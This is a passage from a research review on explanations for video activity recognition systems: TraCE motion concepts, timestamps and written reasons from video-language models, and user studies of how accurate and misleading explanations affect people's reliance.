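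5. Have a video-language model list the objects and places it can identify in the training videos, and filter out duplicates and names that match the videos poorly.
6. Train a layer to estimate all the concept scores from the output of an existing video network.
7. Train a sparse linear layer to predict the label from the concept scores. A penalty pushes most of its weights to zero, so that each label depends on relatively few concepts.

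One of the test datasets, Chiral SSv2, consists of 32 labels from Something-Something V2, grouped into pairs of opposite movements. On this dataset, the third step kept about 1% of paths, and the whole process produced 154 motion, 404 object and 286 scene concepts.

TraCE estimates the motion scores for a new clip from the network's output, without tracking any points. For each of the three concepts that contributed most, the display draws a typical path over the region where Grad-CAM finds the strongest response. These paths show typical movements from the training videos, but a user could easily mistake them for a record of what moved in the new clip.

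The table compares accuracy with and without concepts, using the same underlying network and averaging over five training runs:

| Collection | No concepts | Concepts in words only | DANCE | TraCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person interactions (NTU RGB+D Mutual) | 99.7% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 97.4% |
| Opposite movements (Chiral SSv2) | 86.6% | 77.6% | 81.7% | 84.9% |
| Varied activities (UCF-101) | 89.8% | 88.3% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
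| Simple body movements (KTH) | 91.1% | 89.1% | 91.3% | 91.8% |

TraCE loses one percentage point of accuracy on average, which is minor in most settings. But on the two-person interactions, the error rate rises from 0.3% to 2.6%, so users have nearly nine times as many errors to catch.

### What happens when concepts are removed

If the displayed concepts matter, removing them should change the label. On Chiral SSv2, switching off the five motion concepts with the largest contributions changed the label in 48.7% of clips, compared with 3.7% for five random ones. On UCF-101, the figures were 15.9% and 0.2%. The ranking therefore picks out influential concepts, although random removal is a weak baseline because the sparse layer gives most concepts no weight for a particular label. About 84% of the UCF-101 labels stayed the same without the top five motion concepts, and many of the activities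 in that dataset are recognisable from the objects and the setting.

A second test checked whether the motion concepts represent the movement they appear to show. The researchers gave each concept a direction (left, right, up or down) based on its typical path, and used 572 clips with a known direction. Removing the concepts whose direction matched the clip's lowered accuracy from 81.1% to 56.9%, while accuracy was 82.2% after removing the same number of concepts with the opposite direction. This is good evidence that the model uses direction as the explanation suggests.

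Individual scores are less dependable. The highest-scoring motion concept pointed in the true direction in only 67.5% of clips. Among the five highest-scoring concepts, 76.3% pointed the right way when the label was correct and 45.4% when it was wrong. A mismatch between the lines and the movement could therefore give users a reason to doubt the label, but the researchers didn't test whether people notice it.

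The motion, object and scene concepts may also overlap more than their names suggest. In a single run on Chiral SSv2, TraCE reached 84.2% with all its concepts and 74.6% with only objects and scenes. A list of objects and places shouldn't reveal whether something moved left or right, so if the paired labels were equally common, objects and scenes alone should reach at most about 50%. Some pairs may differ in what is visible, but it is more likely that scores with names like "bottle" also contain information about movement, since they come from a network that processes the whole clip. When the researchers played clips backwards, the top-scoring objects and scenes kept largely the same meaning, but smaller changes in the scores could still indicate direction.

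### What the study participants judged

The researchers recruited 50 adults through the online platform Prolific and paid them £9 each to answer 57 questions, including two attention checks. In 18 of the questions, participants saw a video with two explanations, one from TraCE and one from another method, each showing three concepts. The question was "Which explanation better helps you understand why the model predicted the action?"

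At least 93% of responses favoured TraCE over DANCE, and the same was true for a version of TraCE in which the language model GPT-5.4 described the motion concepts in words. About 78% favoured it over SALF-CBM, which combines a heat map with concept names.

The other 37 questions were about single concepts. Participants saw a concept with the four clips that scored highest on it and rated how well it matched the movements, from 1 to 5. As a check, the researchers sometimes replaced the concept with a random one of the same type:

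| Type of motion concept | Average rating, actual concept | Average rating, random concept |
|---|---|---|
| Paths (TraCE) | 4.22 | 2.67 |
| Poses (DANCE) | 2.52 | 2.55 |
| Words (GPT-5.4) | 2.27 | 1.86 |

The random concepts make the result for paths more convincing, since participants could evidently tell a matching path from an arbitrary one. They couldn't do the same with poses, which the researchers think is because many of the test movements, such as sitting down and standing up, produced poses that looked alike.

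In DANCE's own user study, however, its pose concepts received an average rating of 4.3. The two studies used different videos, and TraCE's videos included moving objects, which poses can't represent. Ratings depend heavily on which clips are used, and in each study the developers of the winning method chose them. Only words received the same low rating, 2.3, in both studies.

Participants judged clarity and fit, but didn't have to decide whether a label was right or find the model's errors. A follow-up with 50 participants, on questions about videos, could not test either ability because it included only cases where both systems gave the same correct answer. People preferred TraCE to concepts in words in 70.4% of comparisons and to poses in 85.6%. The studies therefore provide evidence that people find paths easier to understand, but not that paths reduce over-reliance. Participants also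 couldn't know how the model had reached its answer, so they may simply have chosen the explanation that best described the video.

### Difficulties for lay users

Motion concepts have no names, so a user who sees a curved line over a hand has to decide whether it stands for stirring, wiping or waving, and two people may read it differently. Adding names might not help, because participants rated descriptions in words poorly. Each concept also covers only 16 frames, or 0.64 seconds at 25 frames a second, so a single path can't show how long an activity lasted or in what order two steps happened.

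Users can spot errors in the concept scores more easily for objects than for movements. If the explanation lists "bottle cap", the user can look for one in the footage. But an object can be present and still be a bad reason for the label. In one TraCE example, the model labelled a clip "opening bottle" when someone was only pushing something from right to left, and the bottle cap concept had contributed a lot. A user who saw the cap in the video might well have taken the explanation as confirmation of the wrong label.

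A list of three concepts can also leave out much of what determined the label. Restricting the final layer to an average of five concepts per label lowered accuracy on Chiral SSv2 from 84.2% to 67.7%. Accuracy recovered to 83.8% with about 25 concepts per label, but few users would read a list that long for every label, especially if many of the concepts were unnamed lines.

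## Written explanations and timestamps from video-language models

Video-language models can give their reasons in sentences, so users don't have to guess which movement a line drawn over a hand stands for. If a user asks whether the cook washed her hands, the model might answer, "Yes, from 1:00 to 1:10. She holds both hands under the tap and rubs them together." Users can ask about anything and aren't limited to combinations of 28 labels.

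These models join an image network to a language model, the type of program behind chatbots. They typically produce an answer in four steps:

1. Software picks a number of frames from the video, usually at equal intervals.
2. The image network converts each frame into numbers that describe its content.
3. The language model receives these numbers together with the question. Some models also receive the time of each frame as text, and *Evidence-Backed Video Question Answering* (2026) suggests that this format helps with citing times.
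4. The language model generates the answer piece by piece. Each piece depends on the frames, the question and the text so far.

The reasons and the timestamp come from the fourth step, like the rest of the text. They are also predictions, not a record of how the model arrived at "yes", so they can be wrong even when the answer is right.

### What falls between the frames

If the software takes 32 frames from a ten-minute video, neighbouring frames are 600 / 32 = 18.75 seconds apart. Suppose the cook tastes the soup for three seconds. The chance that even one frame shows this is 3 / 18.75 = 16%. The gap shrinks as the number of frames grows:

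| Frames from a ten-minute video | Gap between frames | Chance that at least one frame shows a three-second action |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 37.5 seconds | 8% |
| 32 | 18.75 seconds | 16% |
| 96 | 6.25 seconds | 48% |
| 384 | 1.6 seconds | 100% |

Even then, one frame may be too few to tell opening from closing.

All four numbers come from recent tests. The model in *What You Ask is What You Ground* (2026) still uses 32 frames, though for much shorter videos. *VideoZeroBench* (Meng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on videos that average 11 minutes and gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol at most 96 frames. A "no" from a model with such a limit may mean only that none of its frames showed the activity. This is another reason to check a "no", which is already the answer that takes the longest to check.

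Meng and colleagues also measured how much it helps to give a model the right footage. Google's Gemini-3-Pro answered 17.0% of their questions correctly from the full video and 21.6% from only the relevant stretches. Its accuracy rose to 41.2% when they also cropped the picture to the relevant regions, which means much of the difficulty is in finding the evidence.

### Patterns visible only over time

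More frames close the gaps, but a model can still fail to use the changes from one frame to the next. *Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) introduces SpookyBench, a set of 451 videos in which every frame looks like random dots. In most of them, the dots inside a hidden word or object drift one way and the dots around it drift the other way. Viewers can see the shape while the video plays but not when it is paused. Six participants identified 98% of the hidden content on average, while every model tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0%.

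Sparse sampling is only part of the reason. At one frame per second, people also scored 0%, so no system could be expected to succeed at that rate. But at 30 frames per second, people reached 95.6%, while the four models tested still scored 0%. Two models also stayed at 0% after training on 400 of the videos. GPT-4o's score rose to 59.1% when the researchers used an older optical-flow method to mark the edges of moving areas on the frames, so the video contained information that the model had not extracted without this help.

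Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the models' architecture prevents them from doing this. Two training runs on a few hundred videos are weak evidence for such a general claim, and newer models seem to have no published SpookyBench scores that would settle it. *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (2026) describes a similar failure in one newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which mistook a planter made of moving dots for a car and recognised it only after the researchers removed the distracting background.

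*TimeBlind* (2026) is closer to recognizing activities in a kitchen, which are much easier to see than shapes in noise. Its paired test items require a model to follow events over time. GPT-5 got everything right in 46.3% of items, compared with 6.3% by chance. Shuffling the frames lowered its score to 3.0%. GPT-5 evidently uses the order of frames, but not reliably enough for a user to trust a label such as "opened" or "closed" without checking it.

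### Whether the cited interval supports the answer

Xiao, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Can I Trust Your Answer?*, introduced a test that many later studies use. They took questions about everyday videos, about 40 seconds long on average, and had annotators mark the stretch that supports each answer. The result, NExT-GQA, measures the overlap between the model's interval and the annotators' interval as intersection over prediction (IoP):

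IoP = time that both intervals share / length of the model's interval

Grounded accuracy is the share of all questions for which the answer is correct and the intersection over prediction (IoP) is at least 0.5. Suppose the annotators marked hand-washing from 1:00 to 1:10. A model that cites 1:02 to 1:05 gets an IoP of 1.0, although the intersection over union is only 0.3. This suits a user, who needs to see some of the washing but not its exact start and end. A model that cites 0:50 to 1:15 gets 10 / 25 = 0.4 and fails, although those 25 seconds show all of the washing. Grounded accuracy can therefore understate how often a timestamp is useful.

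Meng and colleagues use a different rule, which requires an intersection over union above 0.3. The table shows results from both tests, including figures that Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EG-VQA*, report for newer models on NExT-GQA:

| Test | Who answered | Answer correct | Answer and interval correct | Share of correct answers with a correct interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-GQA | FrozenBiLM (2024 study) | 69% | 16% | 23% |
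| | VideoChat-R1.5 | 77.9% | 9.1% | 12% |
| | EG-Reasoner | 78.7% | 23.3% | 30% |
| | People | 93.3% | 82.1% | 88% |
| VideoZeroBench | GPT-5.6-Sol | 18.8% | 6.4% | 34% |
| | Gemini-3.7-Flash | 24.8% | 14.2% | 57% |
| | People (50 questions) | 67.6% | 63.5% | 94% |

*Chain-of-Glimpse* (2026) reports a higher grounded accuracy on NExT-GQA, 32.1%, but this is still far below the human result.

These tests obtained intervals in different ways. FrozenBiLM didn't cite times, so Xiao and colleagues inferred its intervals from the frames it weighted most, which may account for some of its low score. Meng and colleagues asked for the answer and the interval in separate prompts, so a model could point to evidence it hadn't used to answer. They report that accuracy also stayed low when three of the models had to give both together.

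Identifying the right image regions is even harder. When Meng and colleagues also required boxes around the right objects, Gemini-3.7-Flash's score fell from 14.2% to 1.8%, while people scored 55.8%.

Models can answer many questions without finding the evidence in the video because the wording gives the answer away. In one comparison in *Can I Trust Your Answer?*, a language model that received no frames chose the right one of five answers 49.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the best video model. In another example, one model gave two answers that someone might guess without watching the video. Asked why a baby took a present to the sofa, it correctly answered "unwrap it". Asked why there was torn wrapping paper on the floor, it answered that a man had torn it, but a boy had thrown it there.

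Training a model to answer more accurately improves the evidence it gives only slightly. When Huang and colleagues trained an existing model with rewards for correct answers, its accuracy on their own test rose from 28.0% to 36.2%, but its evidence score, which requires both the times and the descriptions of events to match the annotators', rose only from 3.3 to 4.2 out of 100. When they also rewarded good evidence, accuracy reached 42.7% and the evidence score reached 12.3. The three people they tested scored 56.3 for evidence, so even careful viewers often differ from the annotators.

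### Whether the answer depends on the reasons

A correct interval can still be an unfaithful explanation. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, tested this on small models that they had trained to cite a time and a box for every step of their reasoning. They blacked out the cited boxes and ran the model again, then did the same with boxes of equal size elsewhere in the same frames. They call the difference the cite gap:

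cite gap = share of correct answers lost without the cited boxes − share lost without the other boxes

On computer-generated videos of colliding objects, the models lost 9.7% of their correct answers when the cited boxes were blacked out and 4.5% when random boxes were. On real videos, the figures were 2.3% and 2.1%, so the cited boxes mattered hardly more than random ones. Yet these boxes passed the usual check, in which a separate program confirms that a box contains the named object. In one video, a model answered that a baby crawled to a dog and cited boxes around both, but it gave the same answer when both boxes were blacked out.

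The baby and the dog may still have mattered. The models cited two of the 16 frames, but the people and objects they named were visible in about 14. Blacking these out in every frame raised the loss to 10.2%, compared with 5.5% for boxes elsewhere. The training also encouraged loose citations, because the example reasoning for the real videos mostly listed what was visible and rarely explained causes. Larger models with different training might do better, and so might any model when the evidence appears only once.

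*When, Where, and Why* (2026) explains how a model interprets faces in video, and its explanations passed this kind of test. Blurring the frame an explanation marked as most important changed the model's decisions more often than blurring random frames, with scores of 1.28 to 1.76, where 1.0 would mean no difference.

Fan, Li and Zhuang (2026), in *Chains That See, Answers That Don't*, examined written reasons without boxes. They told two sizes of the model Qwen2.5-VL to write at least five steps, each citing a frame, before answering multiple-choice questions. When they swapped in a different video, the text changed almost completely, and 67% of the larger model's answers and 60% of the smaller one's changed too. The reasons therefore depended on the video, but the swap doesn't show that they led to the answers, because the frames could influence each separately. Writing reasons also didn't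 make the answers more accurate. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 53.3% or 51.8%, depending on how strictly the researchers scored unclear answers. The larger model's accuracy also fell, but this may have been chance.

Reasons can also do harm if they contain an invented detail. Once a model has written that a man is holding a red ball, everything it writes afterward depends partly on that statement. *When Thinking Drifts* (2025) found that many wrong answers came from valid logic applied to details that were not in the video.

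Captions can have a similar effect, which matters for cooking videos because they often include on-screen text. In an example from *When Text Hijacks Vision* (2026), a caption described someone shaping an omelette with a whisk, and models confirmed this although the video showed otherwise. *VisualTrust* (2026) reports that models cite such captions in their reasoning as if they were visual evidence.

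Reasoning can help a model avoid answering without evidence. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) replaced videos with blank ones. A version of Qwen3-VL that writes out its reasoning declined to answer 89.2% of the questions, compared with 2.5% for the version that doesn't. When given the wrong video instead, the reasoning version declined 64.2% and the other version 20.3%. The reasoning version therefore still answered about a third of the questions when it had the wrong video.

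### What a lay user can check

Even an unfaithful timestamp can help a user check an answer, but the benefit depends on how often the timestamp is right. On VideoZeroBench, Gemini-3.7-Flash gets about 25 of 100 answers right, and 14 of these come with a correct interval. A user who accepts only answers that the footage in the interval confirms could identify most of those 14 and avoid most of the 75 wrong answers. On NExT-GQA, VideoChat-R1.5 gets 78 of 100 answers right, but only nine of these come with a correct interval. The same user could then under-rely on the model and reject up to 69 correct answers, or have to search the rest of the video for evidence.

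Written reasons are easier to check if they describe something visible. "She holds both hands under the tap" gives the user something to look for at 1:00, whereas "she is following good hygiene practice" sounds convincing but does not. Even a specific reason may describe what usually happens at a sink instead of what happened in this video, and a model can write equally fluently in both cases. *TraCE* adds that neither timestamps nor written reasoning show which movement the model used. Both give a user little help in predicting whether the model will confuse washing hands with rinsing a knife in the next video.

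None of these studies measured whether timestamps or written reasons help people catch a video-language model's errors. The human participants in NExT-GQA, EG-VQA and VideoZeroBench answered the questions themselves rather than reviewing a model's answers. The closest evidence is the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which drawn paths reduced over-reliance in large mazes and written ones did not. But those paths always revealed when an answer was wrong, whereas timestamps often point to the wrong part of the video.

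## What misleading explanations do to users' answers

A timestamp that points to the wrong part of a video may just be useless, or it may mislead a user who would otherwise have answered correctly. Nourani and colleagues tested this in 2020 with the kitchen question-answering system. Some participants saw the system's real explanations and others saw explanations that belonged to different questions, but the system's yes-or-no answers were the same for both groups.

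### Four versions of the kitchen system

The researchers recruited 160 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and assigned 40 to each of four groups. After quality checks, 156 remained:

| Group | System's answer | Explanation | People analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Hidden | None | 38 |
| Answer only | Shown | None | 40 |
| Real explanations | Shown | The model's own | 38 |
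| Mismatched explanations | Shown | Taken from other questions | 40 |

All four groups could play the videos freely. The two groups with explanations also saw the marked segments, the ranked activities and the component scores. The researchers made the mismatched explanations by swapping the model's explanations between questions. They then checked by hand that no swapped explanation was obviously helpful or happened to mark relevant footage.

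The instructions described a cooking competition in which the system could help the judges. Each participant answered 20 yes/no questions, five about each of four videos, with no time limit. The system was right on 16 of the 20, which was below its normal accuracy because the researchers chose the questions so that everyone would see some errors. After each reply, the screen showed the correct answer. Two extra questions, such as whether the sky is dark at night, tested whether people were paying attention.

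The three groups that had seen the system's answers then did a second task meant to reveal their mental models. They got 20 new questions about new videos, without answers or explanations, and had to predict what the system would answer and whether it would be right. At the end, they estimated its accuracy as a percentage.

### Faster but less accurate

People with the real explanations made fewer errors than each of the other three groups and were faster than both groups without explanations. Seeing the system's answer without an explanation made no significant difference to time or errors compared with having only the video.

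People with mismatched explanations answered faster than people who saw only the answer, but they made more errors. They also made more errors than the group with no AI, even though they had the same video player and a system that was right four times out of five.

Nourani and colleagues write that people were always significantly faster with any explanation than without one. Their table of significant differences doesn't fully support this, because it lists no difference in time between the mismatched group and the group with no AI.

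Agreement with the system was highest with real explanations, lower with the answer only, and lowest with mismatched explanations. All three differences were significant. However, the 2020 paper misprints a number in the result of its analysis of variance, a test that compares the differences between groups with the variation within them. The test's degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of groups and participants, should be 2 and 115 for three groups and 118 people, but the paper gives 2 and 150. The researchers may have copied the 150 from the tests of all four groups, where it also appears. The test value, 22.67, would be highly significant with either number.

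After each question, the two groups with explanations also rated how helpful the explanation was. People rated mismatched explanations as useful less often than real ones, but the difference was only just significant. The test values suggest that the type of explanation accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in usefulness ratings, while the version of the system accounts for roughly 28% of the variation in agreement. The second figure also covers the answer-only group, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Even so, a developer who relied on ratings might not notice that the explanations were misleading people.

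In the prediction task, the groups given real, mismatched or no explanations did not differ significantly. They predicted the system's answers about equally well, expected it to be right about equally often, and gave similar estimates of its accuracy. The researchers had expected mismatched explanations to lower these estimates, because meaningless explanations had done so in their earlier experiment with a simulated image classifier.

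They suspect that participants saw too few errors to form a useful mental model, which is plausible, since each person saw only four. The task may also have been a weak test, because a participant could watch the new video, work out the true answer and assume that the system would get it right. This strategy works well with any system that is usually right, and it requires no knowledge of where the system fails. Participants could have estimated the system's accuracy by keeping count, since they saw the correct answer after each question.

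These null results conflict with the 2021 overview's lesson that explanations reduce the gap between perceived and actual accuracy when the system is accurate and the task is easy. The 2020 experiment used an easy task and found no significant difference in perceived accuracy. The null results don't prove, however, that explanations have no effect on mental models.

### The same people, reported again

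In 2023, Roy and colleagues reported a comparison of 80 people, half with explanations and half without. These were almost certainly two of the four groups from 2020, not a second experiment confirming the benefit of real explanations.

The 2020 and 2023 papers describe matching designs, with sessions of 25 to 55 minutes, and in both, 38 people with explanations and 40 without remained after data cleaning. The 2021 overview gives the same test values as the 2023 paper (5.63 for errors, 28.1 for time and 8.00 for agreement) and refers readers to the 2020 paper for details of the study. The 2023 paper lists the comparison among its new contributions and doesn't cite the 2020 paper, so a reader could easily count one result two or three times.

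The 2023 paper is still useful because it prints averages:

| Measure | Answer only | Real explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 13.1% | 9.7% |
| Agreement with the system | 74.4% | 79.0% |
| Time per question | about 49 seconds | about 26 seconds |

The times in this table are corrected. Roy and colleagues report 986 and 517 seconds per question, but these are probably totals for all 20 questions. At 986 seconds each, 20 questions would take nearly five and a half hours. Dividing the reported times by 20 gives times that fit both the length of the sessions and the paper's graph, whose axis ends at 80 seconds.

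### Separating over-reliance from under-reliance

A participant's error rate alone doesn't show whether they accepted too many of the system's wrong answers or rejected too many of its right ones. With yes/no questions, we can work this out from the error rate and how often the participant agreed with the system, because anyone who rejects the system's answer must give the opposite one.

Let a be the share of the system's right answers that people accept, and b the share of its wrong answers that they accept. The system is right 80% of the time, so agreement A and error E are:

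A = 0.8a + 0.2b

E = 0.8(1 − a) + 0.2b

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes b, and adding them removes a. This gives:

a = (A − E + 0.8) / 1.6

b = (A + E − 0.8) / 0.4

Suppose a system is correct 80% of the time, and a group of users agrees with it 80% of the time and answers incorrectly 20% of the time. The group's agreement rate matches the system's accuracy, but users agree with only 87.5% of the system's correct answers (a = 1.4 / 1.6 = 0.875) and with half of its wrong ones (b = 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5).

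The next table applies the formulas to this invented group and to the two real ones. The last two rows are also invented, and show what the results of the mismatched group might have been:

| Group | Agreement | Errors | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 80% | 20% | 87.5% | 50% |
| Answer only | 74.4% | 13.1% | 88.3% | 18.8% |
| Real explanations | 79.0% | 9.7% | 93.3% | 21.7% |
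| Mismatched, invented case 1 | 68% | 22% | 78.8% | 25% |
| Mismatched, invented case 2 | 66% | 18% | 80% | 10% |

Roy and colleagues also counted the accepted answers directly for the two real groups, and their counts match the calculation. Participants who saw explanations rejected an average of 1.1 of the 16 right answers, while those who saw only the answers rejected 1.9, a highly significant difference. Of the four wrong answers, participants accepted an average of 0.9 with explanations and 0.75 without, which was not a significant difference.

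The real explanations therefore reduced under-reliance by helping people confirm right answers, and people did so in about half the time. There was no sign that the explanations helped people catch the system's errors. Nourani and colleagues concluded from the agreement and error rates that the explanations allowed participants to identify these errors, but the answer-only group rejected slightly more of the wrong answers.

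Explanations could still have a modest effect on over-reliance. If the printed spreads are standard deviations, a rough 95% range for the difference runs from 7 percentage points fewer wrong answers accepted with explanations to 13 points more. All participants saw the same four wrong answers, so a different four might have given another result. It would help to know how many of the four were a wrong "yes" and how many were a wrong "no", which takes longer to check.

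The 2020 paper shows its averages in graphs, so only the direction of the differences is available for the mismatched group. Agreement was lower and errors were higher in this group than in the answer-only group. Both changes reduce a, so people with mismatched explanations must have accepted fewer right answers.

Lower agreement reduces b and a higher error rate increases it, so the direction of these two changes doesn't show whether b rose or fell. Both invented cases in the table have less agreement and more errors than the answer-only group, but over-reliance rises in the first and falls in the second. Nourani and colleagues state that these participants were under-relying on the system, not over-relying. They are right about the under-reliance, but they would need the separate counts to show that participants were not over-relying.

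Rejecting right answers does more harm when the system is more accurate. Nourani and colleagues describe a diagnostic system that is right 96% of the time, but whose poor explanations lead an inexperienced doctor to dismiss correct diagnoses. If the doctor accepted only 80% of the correct diagnoses, as in the second invented case, they would reject about 19 of them in every 100 cases and could catch at most four wrong ones. If the system also learned from the doctor's corrections, those 19 mistaken rejections would make it less accurate.

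Even the group with real explanations might not have improved on a better system. A person does better than someone who accepts every answer only if they reject more wrong answers than right ones. If p is the system's accuracy, this requires:

(1 − p) × (1 − b) > p × (1 − a)

With the real explanations, people who relied on the system as participants did in the experiment would do as well as people who accepted every answer if the system were about 92% accurate. Roy and colleagues report that their system's actual accuracy is over 92%, but they don't make clear whether this refers to answers or to labels. If it refers to answers, relying on the system as participants did would be no better than accepting everything. This is only an estimate, because people might behave differently with a system that made fewer errors.

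### Distrust or misdirection

Nourani and colleagues think that participants who saw mismatched explanations that made no sense lost confidence in the system and quickly answered the opposite of what it had answered. They cite the low agreement as evidence against automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output uncritically. They also suggest that poor explanations may have demotivated people and led them to rush through the task.

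But people could also have made these errors because they trusted the explanations. Suppose the cook cuts a carrot at 1:20 and the system correctly answers yes, but the mismatched segment shows the cook washing a knife at 0:40. A user who clicks on the segment sees no carrot being cut and answers no. The list of activities could also mislead them. The real system explains a "no" with partial matches, so a list headed by "wash knife" looks like evidence that nobody cut a carrot.

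The mismatched group's speed fits this reading as well as it fits distrust, because watching a marked segment is quick whether or not it is the right one. The group's time did not differ significantly from that of people with real explanations, who agreed with the system most.

The accuracy estimates are harder to reconcile with distrust. If people distrusted the system, they should have expected it to make more mistakes, but the experiment found no significant difference. The answers shown after each question may have corrected their estimates, but then they should also have reduced the distrust.

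Distrust alone also doesn't explain why the mismatched group did worse than people with no AI. Someone who distrusts the system can ignore it and search the video, and should then do about as well as someone who never had it. People in the mismatched group must have either rejected answers without checking properly or checked the wrong footage.

The misdirection reading also has a weakness. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they had many chances to notice that the segments were misleading. Someone who noticed would probably have gone back to searching the whole video, which takes longer. But the group stayed fast on average, so either many people didn't notice or they noticed and stopped trying.

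The two readings make different predictions about "no" answers. Distrust should lead people to reject the system's answers whether they are yes or no. An irrelevant segment makes an activity seem absent, so misdirection should lead people to answer no more often, whatever the system's answer is. Compared with the answer-only group, the mismatched group should therefore differ as follows:

| System's answer | If distrust is the cause | If misdirection is the cause |
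|---|---|---|
| Correct yes | More rejections | More rejections |
| Correct no | More rejections | No more rejections, perhaps fewer |
| Wrong yes | More rejections | More rejections |
| Wrong no | More rejections | No more rejections, perhaps fewer |

Neither paper splits its results this way or gives the number of correct answers that were yes, but the researchers could do this with the responses they already have. They could also look at each person's first question, where distrust should have little effect because it takes time to build up, while misdirection can happen at once. If the video player recorded what people watched, those records would show whether the people who rejected a correct "yes" had seen the activity. If most of them watched only the marked segment, misdirection would be the more likely cause.

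A new experiment could separate the causes more directly by showing people irrelevant segments without the system's answer. They would have no answer to distrust, so if they made more errors than people who saw only the video, the segments would be responsible. An experiment could also mismatch the explanations for half of the questions. Distrust should then also increase rejections on the questions with real explanations, whereas misdirection should affect only the mismatched ones.

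Both causes may have contributed, perhaps in the same person. Misleading segments could cause the first few mistakes, and the on-screen corrections could then make the person doubt everything the system shows. The distinction matters to developers because each cause needs a different remedy. Evidence of the system's accuracy might help people who distrust it, but would do little for people who trust the wrong segment. A warning that the activity may occur elsewhere in the video would be more useful to them.

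### How realistic the mismatched explanations were

Every explanation in the mismatched version was wrong, and the researchers had removed any that happened to be helpful. Real systems rarely fail this way. A system that usually marks the right segment would give people a reason to keep checking the segments it marks, and they might be less prepared for a wrong one.

Real mistakes can also be much more convincing. If the kitchen system labels an orange as a carrot, the segment shows someone cutting a round, orange-coloured object on a board. A hurried user may accept this as evidence of a carrot, which would be over-reliance. The experiment doesn't show how people respond to mistakes like this.

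The experiment also differed from the real kitchen system in how bad explanations related to wrong answers. In the real system, the same model produces both the answer and the explanation, so a segment that doesn't show the activity is a good reason to doubt a "yes". In the experiment, explanations were equally irrelevant whether the answer was right or wrong, and 16 of the 20 answers were right. A participant who rejected every "yes" that the marked footage didn't support would therefore have rejected many correct answers. Rejecting such answers is sensible with the real system, and it failed here only because the researchers had removed the link between the answers and the explanations.

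The mismatched explanations are more like the timestamps from video-language models such as VideoChat-R1.5, which usually answered correctly but rarely cited the correct interval. Even if some of the other intervals it cited were close enough to be useful, a user would often see a right answer next to the wrong footage. A software fault that shifted every segment by 30 seconds would have a similar effect on the kitchen system.

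Nourani and colleagues limit their conclusions to explanations made of components such as actions and objects, and call for separate tests of lower-level explanations. In a heat map, which is one example of a lower-level explanation, a misplaced bright patch might mislead people less than a misplaced segment would, because the rest of the frame stays visible.

They also describe the experiment as a test of veracity, or faithfulness, but the mismatched explanations neither reflected how the model had reached its answer nor showed the footage that people needed. To find out which fault did the harm, researchers could have human annotators mark the segments in which each activity takes place, and show these to users as the system's explanations. These segments would be relevant but unfaithful. If Fok and Weld's theory is right, people would do at least as well with them as with the model's own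 explanations.

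## How early experience shapes later reliance

If a kitchen video system recognises carrots well and pineapples badly, two people can form very different opinions of it. One asks about carrots first and gets a run of right answers, while the other asks about pineapples first and gets a run of wrong ones. Even if they later swap questions, the first person may still trust the system more. Psychologists call this influence of early information on later judgements anchoring, or a primacy effect. In a recency effect, the latest information has the most influence.

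If a user sees five right and five wrong answers and weighs them equally, they will estimate the system's accuracy at 50% in either order. But if the user gives the first five double weight, the estimate is 10 / 15 = 67% when the right answers come first, and 33% when the wrong ones do. Developers of an open-ended search tool have little control over the order, because users decide what to ask and when.

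### Nine rules and thirty videos

In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) tested for anchoring with a searchable version of the kitchen system. They recruited 116 university students, who received course credit. A tutorial introduced a fictional restaurant owner who wanted to know whether her staff had followed the kitchen rules that week. There were 30 videos, six for each weekday, each showing one cook preparing one dish.

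Participants had to decide whether the staff had followed each of nine rules. One rule limited pineapples to three days a week, and another allowed carrots to be cut only on rectangular boards. To find evidence, participants searched for a combination of action, object and location, and the system sorted the videos into matches and non-matches. Most rules needed several searches.

Four of the nine rules concerned things the system recognised reliably, and four concerned things it often mislabelled or missed. The remaining rule, always in the middle of the list, was an attention check. The list began with the rules about strengths for some participants and with those about weaknesses for the others. Participants could work through the rules in any order, but people in pilot tests had gone from top to bottom.

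About half of each group also saw explanations when they opened a video, in the form of marked segments, the three most probable activities and the component scores. The others saw only the video and whether the system had found the activity in it. Six people failed the attention check, which left 110:

| | Strengths first | Weaknesses first |
|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 28 | 26 |
| Without explanations | 29 | 27 |

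Afterwards, participants estimated how accurately the system detected components such as carrots and pineapples. They also predicted whether the system would match each of 12 still images from the videos to a given search. For both tasks, they marked their confidence as low or high.

The table shows which differences were statistically significant:

| Measure | Weaknesses first, compared with strengths first | Explanations, compared with none |
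|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions about rules | Fewer | No difference found |
| Time | No difference found | No difference found |
| Searches per rule | No difference found | Fewer |
| Estimated accuracy on strengths | Lower, and further from the truth | No difference found |
| Confidence in those estimates | Lower | No difference found |
| Estimated accuracy on weaknesses | No difference found | No difference found |
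| Correct predictions of the system's output | No difference found | No difference found |
| Confidence in those predictions | Lower, but only without explanations | Higher, mainly among people who saw weaknesses first |

### Two effects of a good start

People who saw the system's strengths first made more mistakes about the rules but estimated those strengths more accurately. People who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated its strengths. Nourani and colleagues conclude that a good start leads people to over-rely on the system, while a bad start leads them to rely on themselves.

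The evidence for a lasting first impression is fairly good. The strengths-first group encountered the weaknesses last, shortly before estimating the system's accuracy, so it should have given the lower estimates if the latest experience counted most. But the group may have been more optimistic about the system in general, without knowing more about it. Someone who guesses 95% for everything will be nearly right about any component that the system detects well. There was no sign that the group also overestimated accuracy where the system was weak, though the experiment could have missed a difference.

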